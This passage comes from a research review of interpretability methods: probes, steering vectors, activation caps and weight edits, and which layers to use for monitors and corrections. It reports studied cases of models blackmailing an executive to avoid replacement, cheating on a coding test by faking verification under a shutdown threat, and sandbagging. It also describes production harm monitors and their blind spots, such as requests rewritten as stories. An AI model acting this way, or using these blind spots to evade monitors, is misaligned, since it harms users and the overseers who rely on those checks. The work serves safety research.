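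A small exploratory experiment with Gemma 3 12B found similar timing for blackmail. The prompt states that the model faces replacement and includes compromising information about an executive. About two thirds of the runs ended in blackmail. A probe couldn't reliably predict the outcome when the reasoning first mentioned the information, but its AUROC reached about 0.74 by the end. Steering along the direction that separated the two outcomes barely changed the blackmail rate, and removing that direction at every layer turned the output into gibberish. The steering tests used only 15 to 20 runs per condition, so they could easily have missed modest effects.

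### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a useful test of planning because the first line of a couplet constrains a word that the model won't write until the end of the second. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the best-known result, from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Changing these features at the line break changed how the next line ended, but making the same change at other tokens had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

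Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in open models. They swapped states between couplets with different rhymes, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the state at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Swapping the state at the line break started to work at about the same depth and moved the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of this information. Haim and McNamee found the same handover in calendar sums, but in the couplets the word it determines comes about eight tokens later.

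Of the models that Ma and Rui patched, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state there, but swapping that state had almost no effect. These models seem to look back at the first line's last word when they produce the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B also uses the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme there works in that model but fails in Llama 3.1 8B.

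A model may also choose a rhyme early without writing a line that leads up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering rhyme features changed the rhyme in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words before the new rhyme didn't make it easier to predict. There is therefore little sign that these models compose the line around its ending.

In models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found no plan at the line break. Injecting a rhyme word's feature there made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole state at the line break, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These small models appear to choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

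### A test of irrevocability

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) had argued that small models commit early and irrevocably. In this pattern, which Jacopin calls "prolepsis", attention heads carry a choice forward and no later layer corrects it. In the main example, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a poem missing only its final word, suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "out", and injected one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from almost nothing to 0.457 when done at the last token of the prompt, but had no effect at any other token. A July 2026 correction acknowledges that this position, right next to the output, differs from the line break that matters in Claude.

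Jacopin also tested whether the choice could be reversed by injecting a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509, and that of "back" stayed below 0.00002. Jacopin concludes that the later layers can't override the choice.

The test is weaker than it sounds because the injection of "around" began late, at layer 22 of 26, and continued through layer 25. The correction was therefore competing with a push the experimenter was still applying, so the result is weak evidence about choices the model makes on its own. Jacopin also points out that one attention head involved in the choice didn't react to the correction at any strength, but that head is in layer 21, so nothing added in layers 23 to 25 can affect it during the same pass. Jacopin concedes that the result may reflect a general tendency of transformers not to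 reverse a strongly favoured token.

The other evidence comes from factual recall in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, where Jacopin replaced the states at the subject's tokens, four layers at a time. Replacing them in the first four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, while replacing them in the last four changed none of 596. By then, information about the subject has probably moved to later tokens, as in Zahedi and colleagues' country swaps. The result therefore shows that the model has committed to an answer only in the sense that changes at the subject's tokens no longer alter it.

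Both tests also take place within the pass that produces a single word, so they don't show whether a model could change course in later words, as the reasoning models in Boppana and colleagues' study did when they backtracked.

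## Where to place monitors and corrections

A monitor can work at a layer where no correction would. Most monitors act from outside the network, by stopping a reply or sending it for a closer check, so they need a layer where a property can be read reliably across different inputs, even if the answer can no longer change there. A steering vector or a limit on activations has to be applied at a layer where the outcome can still change. A change to the weights has to be tested to check that the behaviour doesn't return through another pathway in the network.

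### Monitors that read one layer or all of them

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers at each token as the model writes, so the researchers didn't have to choose a layer. The monitor smooths the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger it. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe missed more harmful exchanges when it read fewer layers.

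Different layers may carry different evidence of harm, which would fit the finding that probe performance peaks at widely different layers across studies. But a probe on more layers also has more weights to fit, which could account for part of the gain. Reading the extra layers takes little added computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 times less computation per token than running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

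The probe doesn't block anything by itself. When its score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

This system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier version without the probe. That rate would predict 1.7 in the newer test, so the counts are too small to show that the new system is harder to get past. The evidence for its roughly eightfold saving in computation is much clearer.

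In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google has since deployed. With the layer fixed, performance depended heavily on how a probe combined its scores across tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. A linear probe that instead used the highest value of a moving average missed only 2%, but its false alarm rate on harmless long prompts was 14%, up from 0.5%.

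Kramár and colleagues selected a design that weights the tokens within each stretch of ten and takes the highest-scoring stretch. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless prompts, but it missed 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

Neither study shows that a middle layer is the best place for a monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that using more layers helped, and Kramár and colleagues got most of their improvement without changing the layer. Both found that combining a probe with a language model gave fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars in Kramár and colleagues' Gemini study are wide. The choice of layer is less critical in this combination because the probe only has to flag cases for a closer look.

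A probe detects only the property that researchers trained it on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild it from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description has probably kept much of the original's content. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing so.

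*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words as a focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey considers monitoring activations more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to catch. But a description of an activation is based on a single layer and token, so it can miss information held elsewhere.

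### Detecting a behaviour without being able to stop it

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests that removing the signal the monitor has found instead can fail, even when the probe is accurate.

In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, the model has failed a coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified, and it did so in 26% of unsteered runs. A probe trained on activations from the replies could distinguish cheating from honest replies. Subtracting the probe's direction at every token left the average cheating rate about the same according to one AI judge and lowered it by 9 points according to another, with most of that drop coming from one condition.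 A different direction came from stories about agents with and without authorisation. Steering against it at layer 17 of 26 lowered cheating by 5 to 45 percentage points in most conditions.

The post's experiments don't support its conclusion that adding a vector works and suppressing one doesn't. The two interventions used different directions, and the author never tried suppressing the emotion directions that had worked when added. Suppression may have failed because the probe learned what cheating looks like once the model is already writing it, in which case its direction would be a consequence of the choice to cheat. The evidence is also weak. It comes from one researcher and one small model, the two judges often disagreed, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

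In the same experiment, probes that read the prompt before the reply began scored 0.80 to 0.90 (where 0.5 is chance) when their training data included examples from every condition. Probes trained without any examples from one condition scored close to chance on that condition. They had apparently learned to recognise the conditions, some of which produce more cheating than others. A high probe score at a layer therefore doesn't show that a monitor placed there will work on new kinds of input.

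### Caps on a model's persona

When a chat model plays a role, its activations move away from those of its default assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this along a direction v that points from the average role-playing state to the average default state. The paper's method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the state's position along v:

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Suppose v is scaled to length 1 and τ is 5. A state at 7 along v stays where it is, while a state at 3 moves up by 2. A steering vector would have moved both states.

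The researchers capped bands of neighbouring layers, varying each band's centre and width. The best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving ability came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (depths of 0.72 to 0.83 on the common scale) and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (0.70 to 0.89). Harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used those tests to choose the setting.

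They report that capping helped only when applied to several layers at once. Tan and colleagues' account of writing and reading in their sandbagging study suggests a reason. If later layers keep writing the role after a cap, the capped band has to include all of them. This would also explain why the bands lie later than most of the layers where steering whole replies has its peak effect, since the cap sets a minimum and has no effect until the state drops below it. By contrast, adding the axis at just one middle layer reduces harmful replies.

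A cap also needs a threshold that suits the input. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. At layers 46 to 53, the model's default state was above the English thresholds only in English.

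A cap calibrated in English would therefore change the model's default state in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. The published threshold leaves little margin because it is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. Yoo and colleagues didn't run the cap in these languages, so their work doesn't show whether it would make the replies worse. But a developer who checks only English could choose the right layers and still intervene on almost every conversation in Swahili.

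The axis is less useful for detecting harm than for preventing it. In conversations where the first turn assigned a role and the second made a harmful request, the state's position on the axis in the first turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model then gave a harmful reply. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. A monitor for harm would have to distinguish these roles, but a cap can pull both back toward the assistant without doing so.

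### Changes to the weights

Unlearning methods change a model's weights so that it loses a piece of knowledge or an ability. Guo and colleagues' experiments with false sports facts showed that the prompts used in training are a poor test of where to make the change.

A developer could therefore compare candidate layers by how often the old answer returns under other conditions. The test should include reworded questions, other answer formats and long written reasoning, since edited models sometimes go back to the old fact partway through their reasoning. Yoo and colleagues' results are a reason to add other languages. The developer can then probe the layers below the change for the old fact, and retrain the model on half of the removed items to see whether the other half comes back too, as Guo and colleagues did.

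Rerouting methods, such as the circuit breaking that defeated single-layer corrections in Tan and colleagues' study, change the internal states across a band of layers. This makes sense for disrupting a behaviour that has several routes through the network, because a change at one layer would leave other routes open. A probe or cap fitted to the original states may no longer suit the rerouted ones, so a developer should fit both after this kind of training and check the monitor again on inputs that it used to catch.

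### Choosing a layer without testing them all

A full sweep is expensive because the best strength differs between layers. With 22 layers and five strengths, an experimenter has to run and score 110 settings for each behaviour. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank the layers first, using only the activations from which they build the steering vector. At each layer they project the examples with and without the behaviour onto the line between the two averages and compute

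d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs, and trying the top three layers takes 15. Hundia and colleagues tested both methods on five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each method recovered.

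| Where the steering vector comes from | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| average over all tokens of a written reply | 89% | 100% |
| last token before a written reply | 80% | 99% |
| last token of a written reply | 33% | 90% |

Some clear failures don't show in the medians. For survival instinct in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors averaged over the reply, the behaviour score was 0.23 without steering and 0.76 at the best layer, but the top three layers by d′ reached only 0.50. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering changed that behaviour at hardly any layer, and steering at the top-ranked layer weakened it slightly. Vectors from the last token of a reply also did badly in Qwen. Steering at the top three layers raised the score for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 0.44 to only 0.60, although 0.93 was possible.

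"Best" here means the best of layers 10 to 31. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, that range leaves out the last quarter of the network, so the ranking would miss any peak there.

The success of d′ seems to conflict with the gap between reading and steering that Wang and colleagues found. One difference is that d′ measures separation along the steering vector itself, whereas a probe can use any direction that separates the examples. A probe's accuracy also stops rising once it reaches 100%, while d′ can keep growing and so still distinguish between layers. However, d′ isn't a good monitor, because a written reply's position along the steering vector didn't reliably show whether the reply displayed the behaviour. Unlike Billa's logit-lens predictor, d′ doesn't need a known answer word.

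A steering vector averages the differences in activations within pairs of examples. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) argues that layers should be scored by how widely those differences are spread, not by separation. Its method rescales the activations, treats each pair's difference as a point, and joins the points by the shortest possible tree. The layer with the longest tree gets the highest score. In a simple case, where the averages stay fixed and the examples become more varied, the tree grows while the separation shrinks, so the two scores can rank layers in opposite orders.

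The study compares several ways of choosing layers on six personality traits in five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the average probabilities of the desired answer when steering at one layer, calculated from the published results for each model:

| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the desired answer |
|---|---|
| no steering | 75.3% |
| separation alone | 76.5% |
| at random | 76.6% |
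| LayerNavigator (separation plus agreement in direction) | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, all differences scaled to the same length | 79.2% |

Choosing by separation was no better than choosing at random. This matters for d′ because, for two groups of equal size on the same activations, the separation score used here equals d′² / (d′² + 4) and so ranks the layers in the same order. The two studies may disagree because Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer and kept the best, while Nguyen and colleagues used one strength throughout. Hundia and colleagues also compared their choices with the best layer but not with a random one. If many layers steer almost equally well, a random choice could recover much of the gain too.

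The results for TopoSteer are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that the version that scales every difference to the same length beats LayerNavigator 10 times, ties once and loses four times when steering one, two or three layers at once. The standard version wins seven times, ties once and loses seven times. The scaled version's better record fits poorly with their argument that the lengths carry information other methods ignore. With one layer, nearly all of the scaled version's lead over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen2.5-3B.

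In one example from that model, three layers were steered for conscientiousness. LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, while the scaled version selected layers 33 to 35, at the end of the 36-layer network. The probability of the desired answer was 52% with LayerNavigator's selection and 85% with the scaled version's. However, the example measured only a single "Yes" or "No" answer, and late layers may be less suitable for steering a longer reply.

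Testing layers directly still gives better results. Nguyen and colleagues also ran W2S-Multi, which learns from labelled trials which layers to steer for each input. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about 16 minutes in total instead of 8. When trials are this quick, it makes more sense to use a score to shorten the list of layers to test than to pick the final layers.

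### A procedure for one model

A score or a probe can point to a layer where the chosen direction has no more effect than a random one. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) picked the layer where a probe best predicted refusal, then added vectors there while the model answered harmless requests. These vectors included the probe's refusal direction and the part of that direction captured by a small set of sparse-autoencoder features (the refusal subspace). They repeated both tests with random counterparts. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

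| Added at the chosen layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| refusal direction | 24.0% | 8.9% |
| random direction | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| refusal subspace | 32.8% | 11.7% |
| random subspace | 17.7% | 9.4% |

In Llama, the refusal direction had an effect that the random direction lacked. In Qwen, both raised refusals by the same amount, so without the random control the rise would have looked like evidence that the refusal direction works. Reversing the refusal direction in Qwen didn't reduce refusals either. The refusal subspace did better than its random counterpart in both models. Miao and colleagues tested only the layer chosen by the probe, so the single direction might still have worked at another layer in Qwen.

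The following procedure includes such controls. In this example, a developer wants to make Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, agree less readily with users' mistakes.

1. Read every layer. Collect pairs of replies that do and don't give in to the user, and save the activations. Compute the average difference and d′ at each layer. For a monitor, also train a probe at each layer and test it on kinds of question that were absent from its training data.
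2. Choose about eight layers to test. Take the three with the highest d′ and add five spread evenly through the network, such as 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. If one of the evenly spaced layers wins, the score has failed for this behaviour, and its neighbours deserve a test as well.
3. Steer at each of these layers with five strengths, setting each strength as a share of the state's length at that layer. This takes 40 runs. At a middle strength, repeat the test with three random directions of equal length, which adds 24 runs. A full sweep of 32 layers would take 160 runs before any controls.
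4. Reverse the vector. If both signs push the behaviour the same way, the intervention is probably disrupting the model. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, strengthening and removing the same feature both raised cheating by about 25 points.
5. Vary the tokens at the two or three best layers. Steer only while the model reads the prompt, then only over the first 20 tokens of the reply, then throughout. Kwon's refusal experiments suggest that the early tokens may be enough, which would leave the rest of the reply untouched.
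6. Check for side effects. Measure general ability, readable text, refusals of harmful requests and behaviour in other languages.
7. Choose the setting with the largest advantage over the random directions among those that pass these checks, and measure it again on new questions. The winner of many noisy comparisons will usually look better than it is.

The developer needs to set the limits in step 6 before seeing the results. Hundia and colleagues, for instance, discarded any setting where more than three of 32 replies were no longer fluent, because a judge can mistake nonsense for the target behaviour. Miao and colleagues found a less visible problem in Llama when they tried to undo the extra refusals that emotional language causes. Reversing the shift that this language produces along the refusal direction did not change how many harmless requests the model refused, but it led the model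 to answer some harmful requests that it had previously declined. A random direction had the same effect. Using the refusal subspace instead slightly reduced the unwanted refusals without leading the model to answer more harmful requests.

To learn when the model commits, the developer also has to test the layers above the best-scoring one until the effect disappears. A layer just below that limit is risky even if it scores well, because a small change in training could move the limit. In Tan and colleagues' sandbagging models, the window of effective layers shifted by many layers between random seeds, so a developer should repeat at least a short version of the sweep after each new round of training.

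### One layer or several

It is better to start by adding a vector at one layer, because the cause of any change is easier to identify and the vector has fewer places to interfere with something else. More layers sometimes help. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the desired answer under LayerNavigator rose from 81% with one layer to 86% with three. In Qwen2.5-3B, when layers were chosen by separation alone, the probability fell from 61% to 56% as more were added, compared with 64% without steering.

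Nguyen and colleagues add a full-strength vector at every chosen layer, so steering at three layers may work better than steering at one only because the total steering strength is greater. Giving each of the three layers a third of the strength would be a fairer test of whether spreading the intervention helps.

Caps don't accumulate across layers the way added vectors do. If the first cap's effect lasts to the next layer, the state is already above the minimum there and the second cap changes nothing. Capping a wide band of layers is therefore less likely to overcorrect than adding vectors across one, although each layer still needs a threshold that suits its inputs.

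A developer can check whether a correction needs more layers by applying it at one layer and reading the corrected value in the layers above. If the value drifts back, the layers above are writing the signal again, and correcting those layers too should help. If the value stays corrected but the behaviour doesn't change, capping the same direction in later layers is unlikely to work any better. The model may already have used the signal below that layer, which an earlier intervention would show, or it may never have used that direction.
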